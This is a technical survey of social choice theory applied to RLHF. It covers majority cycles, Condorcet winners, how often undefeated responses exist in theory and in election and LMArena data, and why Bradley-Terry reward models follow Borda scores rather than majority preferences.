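If the developer knows the order of the responses on the line, they can find each person's favourite by repeatedly halving the line. The developer asks whether the person prefers the middle response or the one next to it. The answer shows which half contains the favourite, and the developer then repeats the question on that half. For a thousand responses, this takes about ten questions per person.

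*Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees* (2016) extends this approach to responses arranged as a tree, a branching structure without loops. For example, a plain answer might sit at the centre, with separate branches for increasingly technical, detailed and informal versions. Each person must like responses less the further they lie along any path from their favourite. There is then always a response with no more than half of the favourites on any one branch leading from it. This response can't lose to a rival on any branch, because at least half of the people have their favourite outside that branch and prefer this response to the rival. The paper's method divides the tree into paths, finds the winner on each path and compares those winners. If the number of people is even, the method leaves one person out. Adding that person back can at worst turn a narrow win into a tie, so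 the chosen response remains undefeated.

Length is a favourable case for single-peakedness, because everyone agrees which summary is longer. Even so, a person might like both a two-sentence summary and a full account but see no point in anything between them. The condition also fails easily if the summaries differ in accuracy or tone as well as length, since a person may then prefer a longer summary for other reasons.

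### Value restriction

Amartya Sen's value restriction, from 1966, covers single-peaked preferences and many others. When everybody ranks the responses without ties, it requires every set of three responses to include one that nobody ranks best of the three, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks worst. Single-peaked preferences satisfy this because nobody ranks the middle response on the line worst of the three.

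Value restriction rules out majority cycles. Suppose that a beats b and b beats c. More than half of the people prefer a to b and more than half prefer b to c, so somebody belongs to both majorities and ranks the three responses abc. If a did not beat c, at least half would prefer c to a. That group would overlap with each of the two majorities, so somebody would rank the responses bca and somebody else would rank them cab. Each response would then appear once in every position across the three rankings, which value restriction forbids. So a must beat c, which means that majority preference is transitive and contains no cycle of any length, even if some pairs of responses tie.

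The condition can hold even when the responses have no natural order along a line. Suppose a model can refuse a request or answer it in one of two ways. People who think it should answer rank the refusal last, and people who think it shouldn't rank the refusal first. Nobody ranks the refusal between the two answers, so these three responses can't form a majority cycle, however people rank the two answers against each other.

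The condition is hard to meet across a large set of responses. Ten responses form 120 sets of three, and each set must contain a response that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second or nobody ranks third within the set. A single annotator with an unusual ranking can violate this requirement, although a violation doesn't have to produce a cycle. If 98 people rank three responses abc, one ranks them bca and one ranks them cab, every response appears in every position, but a still beats b by 99 to 1 and c by 98 to 2.

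### Responses that differ in several ways

People usually care about more than one quality of a response. Political scientists represent such preferences by placing options in a space with several dimensions, which for responses might include length and formality. In the simplest version, each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 how much symmetry an undefeated point needs. A point x is undefeated if all the people whose ideal point isn't x can be paired so that x lies directly between the two ideal points in each pair. The people who prefer a rival z to x are those whose ideal points are on z's side of the line halfway between x and z (or the plane, in more dimensions). Since x lies between the two ideal points in each pair, at most one of them can be on z's side. So z never gets more than half of the votes.

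A small change in one person's position can upset this balance. If four people are at the corners of a square and a fifth is at the centre, the centre beats every other point. But suppose one corner person moves slightly round the circle towards a neighbour. That person, the neighbour and the person in the opposite corner now lie on one side of some line through the centre. All three prefer a point slightly towards their side, so the centre loses to it by three votes to two. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, call this kind of symmetry highly unlikely in large national elections.

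When three people's ideal points form a triangle, no point is undefeated. If a point x is not on the line through two of the ideal points, the nearest point on that line is closer than x to both ideals, so those two people form a majority that prefers it to x. No point lies on all three such lines, so every point loses to some other point.

Without Plott's symmetry, cycles can spread across the whole space. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 and 1979 that, under broad conditions, a series of majority votes can then lead from any point to any other. In the triangle example, a point's mirror image across the line through two people's ideals is exactly as far from each ideal as the point itself. A point just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both ideals, so it beats the original by two votes to one. Repeating this with each side of the triangle in turn eventually moves the point as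 far away as one likes. Once it is far enough from a given destination y, all three people would vote to move to y.

If a developer replaced a response whenever a majority preferred a new one, a series of replacements could end with a response that everybody likes less than the original. Whoever chose the order of the proposals would have great influence over the result. In politics, Barbaro and Kurella describe this danger as agenda-setting power.

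For judgements of model outputs, Plott's condition would require tastes to balance exactly around some response. For each person who wants it longer and more formal, another would have to want it shorter and less formal in the same proportion. But these results assume that every point in the space is available. When people choose from a short list of texts, one may be undefeated only because the texts that would beat it are not on the list.

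### Requiring more than a majority

Another way to guarantee an undefeated response is to say that y defeats x only if the share of people who prefer y exceeds some threshold above one half. The majorities in a cycle of r responses can't all exceed (r − 1)/r, which is two thirds for a cycle of three. With m responses, a threshold of (m − 1)/m therefore prevents every cycle, so some response is undefeated. For five responses, the threshold is 80%.

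Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that a lower threshold can be enough if the options form a space of d dimensions. Under standard assumptions about that space and people's preferences, some option is undefeated when replacing it requires more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. The threshold is one half on a line, two thirds in two dimensions and three quarters in three.

When policies are points in a d-dimensional space and people prefer whatever is closest to their ideal, there is a policy x that no rival beats with more than d/(d + 1) of the people. Any region that lies on one side of a flat boundary and contains more than d/(d + 1) of the ideal points leaves out fewer than 1/(d + 1) of the people, so any d + 1 such regions share at least one person's ideal point. By Helly's theorem, a standard result about convex sets, some point x then belongs to all of these regions. If more than d/(d + 1)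 of the people preferred a rival z to x, their ideal points would lie in one such region on z's side that excludes x, which is impossible because x belongs to all of them.

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found in 1988 that if a rival needs 64% of the votes to win, some option is undefeated in any number of dimensions, provided opinions are spread smoothly around a single centre. Suppose that ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region, one without holes or dents. In d dimensions, any flat cut through the region's centre of gravity leaves at most 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d of the people on either side. This limit is 50% in one dimension and about 56% in two, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, as the number of dimensions grows. No rival can therefore win 64% of the votes against the centre of gravity. Caplin and Nalebuff later extended the result to a wider class of distributions that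 includes the normal distribution.

For model outputs, Greenberg's threshold is useful only if people judge responses on a few shared dimensions. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% threshold also requires that opinion not divide into separate camps. Condorcet's three groups are divided this way, and their cycle persists under a 64% threshold because each majority in it is two thirds.

Being undefeated also means less under a higher threshold. The largest majority in the five-response table is 63%, so under a 64% rule all five responses are undefeated, even d, which loses to each of the other four by simple majority. Such a rule may suit deciding whether to replace a response already in use, but it helps little in choosing among new ones.

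### Arrow's theorem is a different claim

Discussions of majority cycles often cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in its first form in 1950. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. Suppose that there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two. A rule must produce a complete and transitive collective ranking for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings, with ties allowed in both. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

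- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Simple majority comparison meets all three, but it fails because the preferences it produces are not always transitive, as Condorcet's example shows. Arrow's theorem establishes more broadly that no other rule can succeed for every combination of rankings either.

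Whether an undefeated response exists depends on the particular population and set of responses. Arrow's theorem holds whether or not that population has a majority cycle, so it can't show that a given prompt lacks an undefeated response. An undefeated response can exist even when majority preferences are intransitive, because a Condorcet winner can exist outside the cycle. Liu and colleagues also distinguish their theorem about rewards from Arrow's, because theirs concerns whether a reward can represent the majority preferences that people actually have.

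*Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (Lahiri, 2023) gives a related result about choosing options instead of ranking them. It concerns rules that select one or more winners from each combination of strict rankings and meet two conditions. First, the rule never selects an option if everybody prefers some other option to it. Second, if the rule selects x and rejects y for one combination, it never selects y for any other combination in which each person ranks x against y the same way. If such a rule must work for every combination, one person's preferences determine the result.

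But if the rule only has to work where a Condorcet winner exists, choosing that winner satisfies both requirements without a dictator. This solution fails when ties are possible. Lahiri shows that with six voters, no rule can both satisfy the requirement about x and y and always select a single undefeated option where one exists.

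## How often an undefeated response exists, in theory and in data

Few real populations meet conditions such as single-peakedness exactly, but an undefeated response may exist anyway. The probability that one exists depends on how people's rankings are distributed, so every theoretical estimate assumes a distribution. The estimates range from almost 0 to almost 1.

### Three responses

Suppose three people rank three responses, and each person is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings. Social choice theorists call this assumption the impartial culture. It makes all 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations equally likely. A cycle arises only if the three people hold Condorcet's rankings (abc, bca and cab) or the reverse of each (cba, acb and bac). The three people can hold each of these sets in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

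Larger groups have slightly more cycles. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, credit Guilbaud with the formula for very many voters, which puts the probability of a Condorcet winner at

3/4 + (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3),

or about 91.2%. The other 8.8% is the probability of a cycle. Adding responses makes a bigger difference. Their formulas give a winner about 82% of the time with four responses, 75% with five and 68% with six, and they prove that the figure keeps falling towards zero.

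These large crowds are an unusual case, however, because if all rankings are equally likely, the underlying population splits evenly on every pair, and one side wins only because of who happens to vote. In a crowd of a million, a typical lead is about a thousand votes, or 50.05% to 49.95%.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by drawing the population itself at random. They describe a population by the share of it that holds each of the six rankings, and treat every combination of shares that adds up to 100% as equally likely. In their simulation, about 6% of these populations had a cycle.

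Exactly one population in sixteen has a majority cycle. For each of Condorcet's rankings, let d be the share of people who hold it minus the share who hold its reverse, so that d₁ is abc minus cba, d₂ is bca minus acb and d₃ is cab minus bac. The margin of a over b is then d₁ + d₃ − d₂, that of b over c is d₁ + d₂ − d₃, and that of c over a is d₂ + d₃ − d₁. All three margins are positive exactly when d₁, d₂ and d₃ are positive and could be the sides of a triangle. The three differences are all positive in one population in eight. Apart from a common scale, they then behave like independent exponential random variables, three of which can form a triangle one time in four. The probability of a cycle in one given direction is therefore 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, and the probability of a cycle in either direction is 1/16.

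Liu and colleagues conclude that cycles are not especially rare even among three responses. But the 6% figure assumes that populations are spread evenly over all possible mixes. Nothing suggests that real populations are, so the figure is not an estimate of how often annotators' preferences form cycles.

### Many responses and a small panel

Their main results concern m annotators who independently rank n responses. The results assume the Luce model instead of the impartial culture, in which case each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then keeps picking from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. If all the weights are equal, the model reduces to the impartial culture. The weights all lie between two fixed positive numbers, A and B.

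A cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses, n, grows. Its probability is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n. To prove this, Liu and colleagues divide the responses into separate groups of three. Each group forms a cycle independently of the others, so more groups mean more chances for a cycle. With three annotators and equal weights, each group has no cycle with probability 17/18, so none of the groups has one with probability (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. A cycle is therefore at least about 85% likely with 100 responses and 99.7% likely with 300.

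With four annotators, a majority cycle needs at least four responses. A strict majority takes at least three votes, so a cycle of three responses would need at least nine votes across its three steps. Each annotator can agree with at most two of those steps, so the four can give it at most eight.

A cycle anywhere in the list rules out a reward that matches every majority, but there may still be a Condorcet winner outside it. The second result concerns that winner. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability that one exists falls as

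n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators, ⌈m/2⌉ is 2 and the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. With a hundred times as many responses, a winner is then about ten times less likely. For five annotators, ⌈m/2⌉ is 3 and the exponent is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, so the same increase makes a winner about 22 times less likely.

This result completes a line of work that began in 1968, when Garman and Kamien conjectured that the probability tends to zero under the impartial culture. May proved the conjecture in 1971 and found the exact rate for three voters. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the rate for every fixed odd number of voters. With three voters and a large number of responses n, the probability is close to 2.78/√n, or about 28% for 100 responses, 9% for 1,000 and 3% for 10,000. Liu and colleagues extended the rate to voters with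 unequal weights and to panels with an even number of voters.

A rough calculation for equal weights shows where the exponent comes from. For a given response, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of its rivals that annotators 1, 2 and 3 rank above it. Each share is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The response loses to any rival that two annotators rank above it, and annotators 1 and 2 both do so for about n·x₁x₂ rivals. To win, the response needs this number, and the matching numbers for the other two pairs of annotators, to be around one or less. This usually means that each share is at most about 1/√n, which happens with probability about n^(−3/2). Since any of the n responses could win, the probability that some response wins is about n · n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

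With five annotators, at least three must agree for one response to defeat another, so each share can be as large as n^(−1/3). The same steps then give n · n^(−5/3) = n^(−2/3).

For an even panel, the probability depends on whether the response must win every contest or only avoid losing. With four annotators, a Condorcet winner exists with probability about 1/n. A response loses only if at least three of the four prefer the same rival, so the rough calculation gives a probability of n^(−1/3) for an undefeated response, which declines much more slowly.

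The full proof also has to handle unequal weights. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent form of the Luce model, in which each annotator draws a score for every response from an exponential distribution with rate λᵢ and ranks the lowest score first. They then fix one response and consider the set of rivals that each annotator ranks above it. Let l = ⌈m/2⌉. If the sizes of the l largest sets multiply to at least n^(l−1)(log n)², some rival almost certainly belongs to all of them, in which case the fixed response cannot win. The product is smaller than this with probability about n^(−m/l), up to logarithmic factors. Summing this probability over all responses gives an upper bound on the chance that any response wins, and a separate argument gives a lower bound with the same exponent.

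### Longer lists and larger panels

Liu and colleagues keep m fixed and let n grow because a panel is finite, while a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses. But annotators are usually a sample, and a developer may care more about the population they come from. In the Luce model, the share of that population who prefer response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of ln λᵢ. If two responses have different weights, most of the population prefers the one with the higher weight. The population's majorities therefore never form a cycle, and a response with the highest weight is undefeated. The cycles in the theorem come from sampling error, because with many pairs of responses, a small panel's majority will differ from the population's on some of them.

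The error shrinks quickly as the panel grows. Suppose there are ten responses and the best has twice the weight of each of the others, so two thirds of the population prefer it to any given rival. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability that the observed share in N independent judgements is too low by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²). The best response loses a contest only if its observed share is too low by at least 1/6. With 101 annotators, the probability of this is at most 0.4% for a given contest, and the probability that it loses at least one of its nine contests is at most 3.3%. With 201 annotators, the latter probability is at most 0.013%.

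A longer list makes little difference here. A panel of 332 keeps the total risk below 1% even with a million responses. No fixed panel is large enough for lists of every length, as the theorem implies, but the length at which a panel becomes too small grows exponentially with the panel's size.

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove a more general result for a fixed number of options and any distribution of rankings. As the number of independent voters grows, the probability that they reproduce the population's majority approaches one in every contest that is not exactly tied. Only the outcomes of exact ties remain random. For instance, if three responses share the highest weight in the Luce model, a large panel has a winner about 91% of the time.

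More annotators won't help if the population itself has a cycle with no undefeated response outside it. A larger sample from Condorcet's three groups would only show their cycle more clearly. Sauermann identifies the distribution that makes a winner least likely, which extends Condorcet's example. The n responses are arranged in a circle, and each voter starts at a random point and ranks them in order around it. With three voters, a winner exists with probability (3n − 2)/n², which is 78% for three responses, 28% for ten and 3% for a hundred. This population is far from evenly split, since all but one in n of the voters prefer each response to the next one round the circle. Gehrlein had argued that the least favourable case was the impartial culture, where voters are evenly split on every pair.

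At the opposite extreme, a winner is certain if everyone ranks the options the same way. Sauermann expects a winner to be more likely in practice than under the impartial culture, because some options are better than others. Her example is that friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list usually agree on one.

The bounds on the weights also matter. The ratio B/A must stay fixed as the list grows, so every added response must be a serious competitor. If the weights are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each annotator ranks the response with the largest weight first with probability greater than 1/2. The probability that at least two of three annotators do so is then also greater than 1/2, so a winner exists more than half of the time, however long the list is.

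Even with bounded weights, the theorem may not be informative for lists of realistic length. If the highest weight is ten times the lowest and there are three annotators, the upper bound on the probability of a winner includes a factor of (2B/A)^(2m) = 20⁶, or 64 million. The bound is then below one only for lists of more than 10¹⁵ responses. The true probability may fall at much shorter lengths, but the proof doesn't establish that.

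Liu and colleagues partly relax the assumption that annotators rank independently. Some annotators may have any rankings, even coordinated ones, as long as enough of the others still follow the Luce model. A panel of five can include one such annotator, but a panel of three can't include any. If a whole panel works from the same guidelines or notices the same factual error, its members may agree far more often than they would if they ranked independently.

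An unlimited supply of responses would also consist largely of near-duplicates. Real annotators would tend to rank two paraphrases of the same answer close together, but the Luce model doesn't include this tendency. A thousand paraphrases of three answers may therefore behave more like three responses than a thousand, apart from trivial cycles among versions of the same answer. An exact copy of a Condorcet winner ties with the original, so neither is still a Condorcet winner, although both are undefeated. The same can happen with policies. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) points out that a set of candidate policies may contain many identical ones.

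### Telling a cycle from noise

Sampling error can produce a cycle even where the population has none. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among three responses. If one large panel judges all three pairs and all rankings are equally likely, a false cycle appears 8.8% of the time. If a different panel judges each pair, the three results are like independent coin tosses. Two of the eight outcomes are cycles, so the probability rises to 25%. With ten equally matched responses and a separate panel for each pair, some response wins all nine of its contests only about 2% of the time. The lack of a winner in such data is therefore weak evidence that the population has a cycle.

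Hoeffding's inequality shows how many judgements are enough. The probability that an observed share is wrong by t or more in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). Ten responses form 45 pairs, and the probability of an error in any of them is at most the sum of the probabilities for each. For every estimate to be within 0.05 of the true share with 95% confidence, we need

45 · 2 · exp(−2N · 0.05²) ≤ 0.05.

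This gives N ≥ ln(1,800)/0.005, or about 1,500 judgements per pair and 67,500 in all. An observed majority above 55% then reflects a real majority, but if the share is between 45% and 55%, the real majority could favour either response.

Confirming a cycle takes far less data when the majorities are wide than when they are narrow. If all three observed majorities in a cycle of three responses were two thirds, 87 judgements per pair would be enough to confirm the cycle with 95% confidence. Narrow majorities require more precise estimates, and estimating all 45 shares to within 0.01 takes about 37,500 judgements per pair.

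Most of this work is unnecessary if a candidate has already been chosen. Only the candidate's nine contests matter, and only errors in its favour need ruling out, so about 1,040 judgements per pair, or roughly 9,400 in total, are enough for the same precision. The candidate must come from earlier data, because anyone who picks the most successful response and then checks it on the same judgements has to allow for errors in all 45 pairs.

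Showing that no response is undefeated requires a confirmed defeat for each of the ten responses, which takes ten pairs. Confirming one cycle isn't enough, because an undefeated response may lie outside it. A sample can show that no rival has more than, say, 55% support against a candidate, but no finite sample can establish that a contest is exactly tied.

Computer scientists study how to use comparisons efficiently in the duelling bandit problem, where a learner picks two options, sees the result of one noisy comparison and uses it to choose the next pair. This lets the learner stop comparing clear losers. But much of this work assumes that a Condorcet winner exists and covers only how to find it. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration of Dueling Bandit* (2020) makes this assumption and lists several earlier papers that do the same. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in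 Dueling Bandits* (2026) also studies problems that have a winner, although its lower bounds include cases where the winner ties with some rivals.

The guarantees in such work don't cover populations without a winner, so an answer from one of these algorithms is not evidence that a winner exists. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that the MSLR-WEB10k web-search datasets it uses have no Condorcet winner. It also points out that whether an option is the winner can depend on contests close to 50%, where a small error changes the answer.

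A learner testing whether an undefeated response exists needs two stopping rules. Both use a confidence interval for the preference share in each pair, wide enough to remain valid after repeated checks. The learner stops if all of one response's intervals lie above one half, since that response is the Condorcet winner. It also stops if every response has at least one interval entirely below one half, since no response is then undefeated. Otherwise it continues, and an exact tie may prevent it from ever stopping.

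### Cycles in elections

Elections provide the broadest evidence on real majorities. Barbaro and Kurella analysed surveys from 253 elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) held in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The surveys averaged about 1,730 respondents. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The researchers turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference and putting unrated options last, and then compared every pair.

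None of the parliamentary elections lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle, and only one of the presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. For comparison, under the impartial culture model, almost a third of large electorates would have no Condorcet winner among six options.

To check for sampling error, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from the respondents of each election. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no sample contained a cycle that left the election without a winner. Such cycles were most common for Peru in 2011, at 18% of samples, and Iceland in 2003, at about 11%. Many Icelandic respondents had given several parties equal ratings. When the researchers broke these ties by adding small random amounts to the ratings, Iceland's figure fell to 2%.

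The Peruvian presidential cycle was not robust either, since almost 74% of the new samples had no cycle. After the researchers applied survey weights to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared from all 10,000 samples, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. In Croatia's 2007 election, however, the weights produced cycles in 11.4% of the samples.

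Cycles below a Condorcet winner were also rare, with four elections having one. In earlier research, Barbaro and Kurella find only two elections that probably had a cycle without a winner, in Denmark in 1994 and in the United States in 2016. They also describe a 2025 study in which Desai and Kalandrakis examined 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that strictly beat all others, but every one had at least one undefeated party.

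Barbaro and Kurella suggest that a few political divisions shape most voters' views of the parties, which makes their rankings much less random than they would be under the impartial culture assumption. Responses to a question about tax policy might divide people along similar lines. There is less reason to expect this of poems or travel plans, which people may judge on many unrelated qualities. The surveys also cover at most nine options, while a language model can generate thousands.

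### Votes on language models

Liu and colleagues say that cyclic preferences also occur in real data, but the study they cite is about Danish elections, not language model responses. Large collections of votes on model outputs do exist, such as those from LMArena, a website where users enter a prompt, see two models' responses side by side and vote for the better one.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a maximal lottery over 23 selected models. They used 37,109 LMArena votes from April to July 2025, covering the four most common prompt languages. The lottery gave all the weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since a maximal lottery can't lose to any option, no other model had a majority against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pooled votes.

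This shows only that one model was undefeated in the sample. The 23 models form 253 pairs, which average about 147 votes each. With that many votes per pair, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees all the vote shares only to within about 18 percentage points, so the result could differ among all LMArena users.

Pooling can also hide differences between groups. Khalaf and colleagues drew two different language groups at random, weighted by their numbers of votes, and asked how often their majorities disagreed about a pair of models. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, the majorities differed 42% to 47% of the time. For example, the English-language votes favoured Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the Chinese, Polish and Russian votes favoured Gemini. But some of these reversals may be noise, because the samples were small, with 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian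 and 5 in Chinese.

The options in this study are also models, which are policies, and the pooled votes estimate their win rates over many prompts. One model can clearly beat another overall even if their responses to a particular prompt form a cycle with a third model's response. Since LMArena users write their own prompts and vote on two responses at a time, the votes can't show how often responses to the same prompt form a majority cycle. To measure that, researchers would need many people to compare the same set of responses, with enough judgements on every pair to rule out noise.

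### Cycles within a single judge

Developers often use a language model instead of people to compare responses. A single model's comparisons can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. This differs from Condorcet's paradox, in which every individual ranking is consistent.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo judge the outputs of three models in pairs, in four scenarios with different performance gaps between the models. They measured how often its preferences were inconsistent and how large the inconsistencies were. Inconsistencies appeared in all four scenarios and generally became more common and more severe as the models became closer in performance. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was more inconsistent on both measures, and its results varied little between scenarios. Xu and colleagues suggest that biases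 largely determined its choices because it couldn't tell good outputs from bad ones.

Different instructions may not solve the problem. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. However, both judges that Xu and colleagues tested are old models, so their results may not apply to current ones.

Researchers can tell which kind of cycle a dataset contains only if the same judge compares all three pairs, preferably more than once. If each judge's choices fit a ranking and the majority's do not, the cycle comes from aggregation. If individual judges' choices are cyclic, a majority cycle may reflect their inconsistency. The election surveys rule out this second explanation because ratings on a scale always give each respondent a consistent ranking. Most LMArena votes can't be used to test it, because a vote on one pair doesn't show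 how the same user would have judged the other two.

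## Whether a trained reward model picks the undefeated response

Even when an undefeated response exists, a reward model trained on people's comparisons may give a different response the highest reward. The usual Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, and a majority can still prefer another response to the one with the best average.

### Why rewards follow Borda scores

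Suppose a developer knows the true preference share for every pair of responses to a prompt and can give each response any reward. Suppose also that both responses in each comparison are independent draws from some distribution D over the candidates. The Borda score of y is the average share of people who prefer it to a rival drawn from D:

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) P(y ≻ z),

where a comparison of y with itself counts as one half.

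Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the Bradley-Terry probability at a reward gap of t. If r(y) rises slightly, the training loss changes at a rate proportional to

D(y) · Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At a minimum the rate is zero for every response, so

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The fitted rewards can therefore mispredict every contest, but they must predict each response's average correctly. If we replace r(y) on the right-hand side with a variable t, we get the same function for every response, and it always increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo, who assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was correct, and credit Anderson and colleagues with a version close to this one.

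The proof requires that some finite rewards minimize the loss. Such rewards exist unless the responses split into two groups and everybody prefers every response in one group to every response in the other. In that case, widening the gap between the two groups' rewards always lowers the loss.

An undefeated response has a Borda score of at least one half, because each share in the average is at least one half. The average Borda score of all responses, weighted by D, is exactly one half, so a Condorcet winner always scores above the average, though it may not have the highest score.

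### A Condorcet winner in second place

Suppose two annotators rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, and three annotators rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Response y₃ beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But y₁ gets the most votes across its two contests, with five against y₂ and two against y₃, for a total of seven. Response y₃ gets three in each contest, for a total of six, and y₂ gets two in all. If the developer samples all pairs equally often, y₁ has the highest Borda score and therefore the highest reward.

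Solving the equations gives rewards of about 1.55 for y₁, 1.24 for y₃ and 0 for y₂. These rewards get every contest wrong to some degree:

| Contest | Actual share | Share predicted by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂ | 100% | 82% |
| y₃ over y₂ | 60% | 78% |
| y₁ over y₃ | 40% | 58% |

The unanimous win over y₂ raises the reward of y₁ so far that the model predicts y₁ beats y₃, although a majority prefers y₃. More data would not help, because these are the rewards for unlimited data. So y₁ is not undefeated, though one could still argue for choosing it, since everybody ranks it first or second while two people rank y₃ last.

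Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who use this example, also tested it by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population with these rankings, using three colours as the responses to a single prompt. After RLHF, the model gave y₁ a probability close to one. When they left y₂ out of the data, the model gave y₁ almost no probability and chose y₃ instead. The experiment shows that the theorem's prediction can hold in actual training, but not how often it does with real prompts and annotators.

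The final policy also depends on the model it started from. If training penalizes drift from that model, each response's probability under the ideal policy is proportional to its original probability times exp(β r(y)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model gives y₃ twice as often as y₁, then with β = 1 the reward gap multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₃ by about 1.4, and y₃ remains more common. With β = 10, the factor is about 21, and y₁ becomes roughly ten times as common as y₃.

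### The choice of pairs

The sampling distribution D can change which response comes first, even if nobody's preferences change. In the example, the Borda score of y₁ minus that of y₃ is 0.5 · D(y₂) − 0.1. So y₁ gets the higher reward if y₂ makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and y₃ gets it if y₂ makes up less.

Near-duplicate responses make this a practical problem. If y₂ is a weak answer that the model often paraphrases, the paraphrases help y₁, because everybody prefers y₁ to each of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, so that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the rewards. But the corrected fit still doesn't follow majorities, since y₁ comes first even when each of the three distinct answers has a weight of one third.

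A developer might also compare some pairs much more often than others, in a way that no single distribution D can describe. Rewards then need not follow Borda scores at all. Suppose people rank three responses as follows:

- 60% rank them a, b, c.
- 20% rank them b, a, c.
- 5% rank them b, c, a.
- 15% rank them c, b, a.

Response a is the Condorcet winner, the first choice of 60% of people, and the response with the highest Borda score when all pairs are equally common. But suppose the developer compares a and b only with c. Since 80% of people prefer a to c and 85% prefer b to c, the fitted model gives a reward of 1.39 to a and 1.73 to b, with c at zero. The model wrongly ranks b above a, and the data contain no direct comparison of the two that could correct the error.

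### Majority-voted labels and Copeland's rule

One fix is to ask several people about each pair and train only on the majority's choice. The label for a pair is 1 for the majority winner and 0 for the loser, whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. If all pairs have equal weight, the derivation of the Borda theorem still applies, but each response's score is the number of contests it wins. Ranking by this number is called Copeland's rule. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests and every other response loses at least one, so the Condorcet winner comes first. In the five-annotator example, y₃ has two wins, y₁ has one and y₂ has none.

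Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this result and call the method Copeland RLHF. Their proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which requires finite rewards. But when there is a Condorcet winner, every label in its contests favours it, so raising its reward always lowers the loss and no finite minimum exists. A small penalty on the squares of the rewards solves this problem. With a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(y)², the condition for a minimum becomes

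wins(y) = Σ_{z≠y} σ(r(y) − r(z)) + λ r(y).

The extra term also increases with the reward, so the rewards are finite and their order still matches the number of wins.

If three responses form a majority cycle, each wins one contest and all three get the same reward. A policy trained on exactly equal rewards would keep the original model's proportions among them, but small training errors can break the tie. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran RLHF on cyclic preferences among colours, whose Borda scores were also equal, the model settled on one arbitrary colour and gave it every time.

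In larger cycles, a single response can get the highest reward even though another response beats it. Suppose A beats B, C and D but loses to E, while B, C and D each beat E. Suppose also that B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Then A has three wins, B, C and D have two each, and E has one. A gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers E, which gets the lowest, to A. The guarantee for Condorcet winners also doesn't extend to every undefeated response. If we add a response F that half of the people rank first and the other half rank last, F ties with all five others and is the only undefeated response. But if a tie counts as half a win, F scores only 2.5, while A scores 3.5.

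### When there is one label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF can respect majorities without this change. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the choices may form cycles. Every label is then 0 or 1, so the ordinary fit follows Copeland's rule. If the recorded choices contain a Condorcet winner, it gets the highest reward, and if they form a consistent ranking, the rewards reproduce it. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice.

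Assuming one label per pair is realistic, because a second label would double the cost of annotation. Requiring a label for every pair is more demanding. An annotator can meet this requirement for a short list of responses by ranking them, and Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of asking labelers to rank four to nine responses. But no developer can label every pair of texts that a model might produce.

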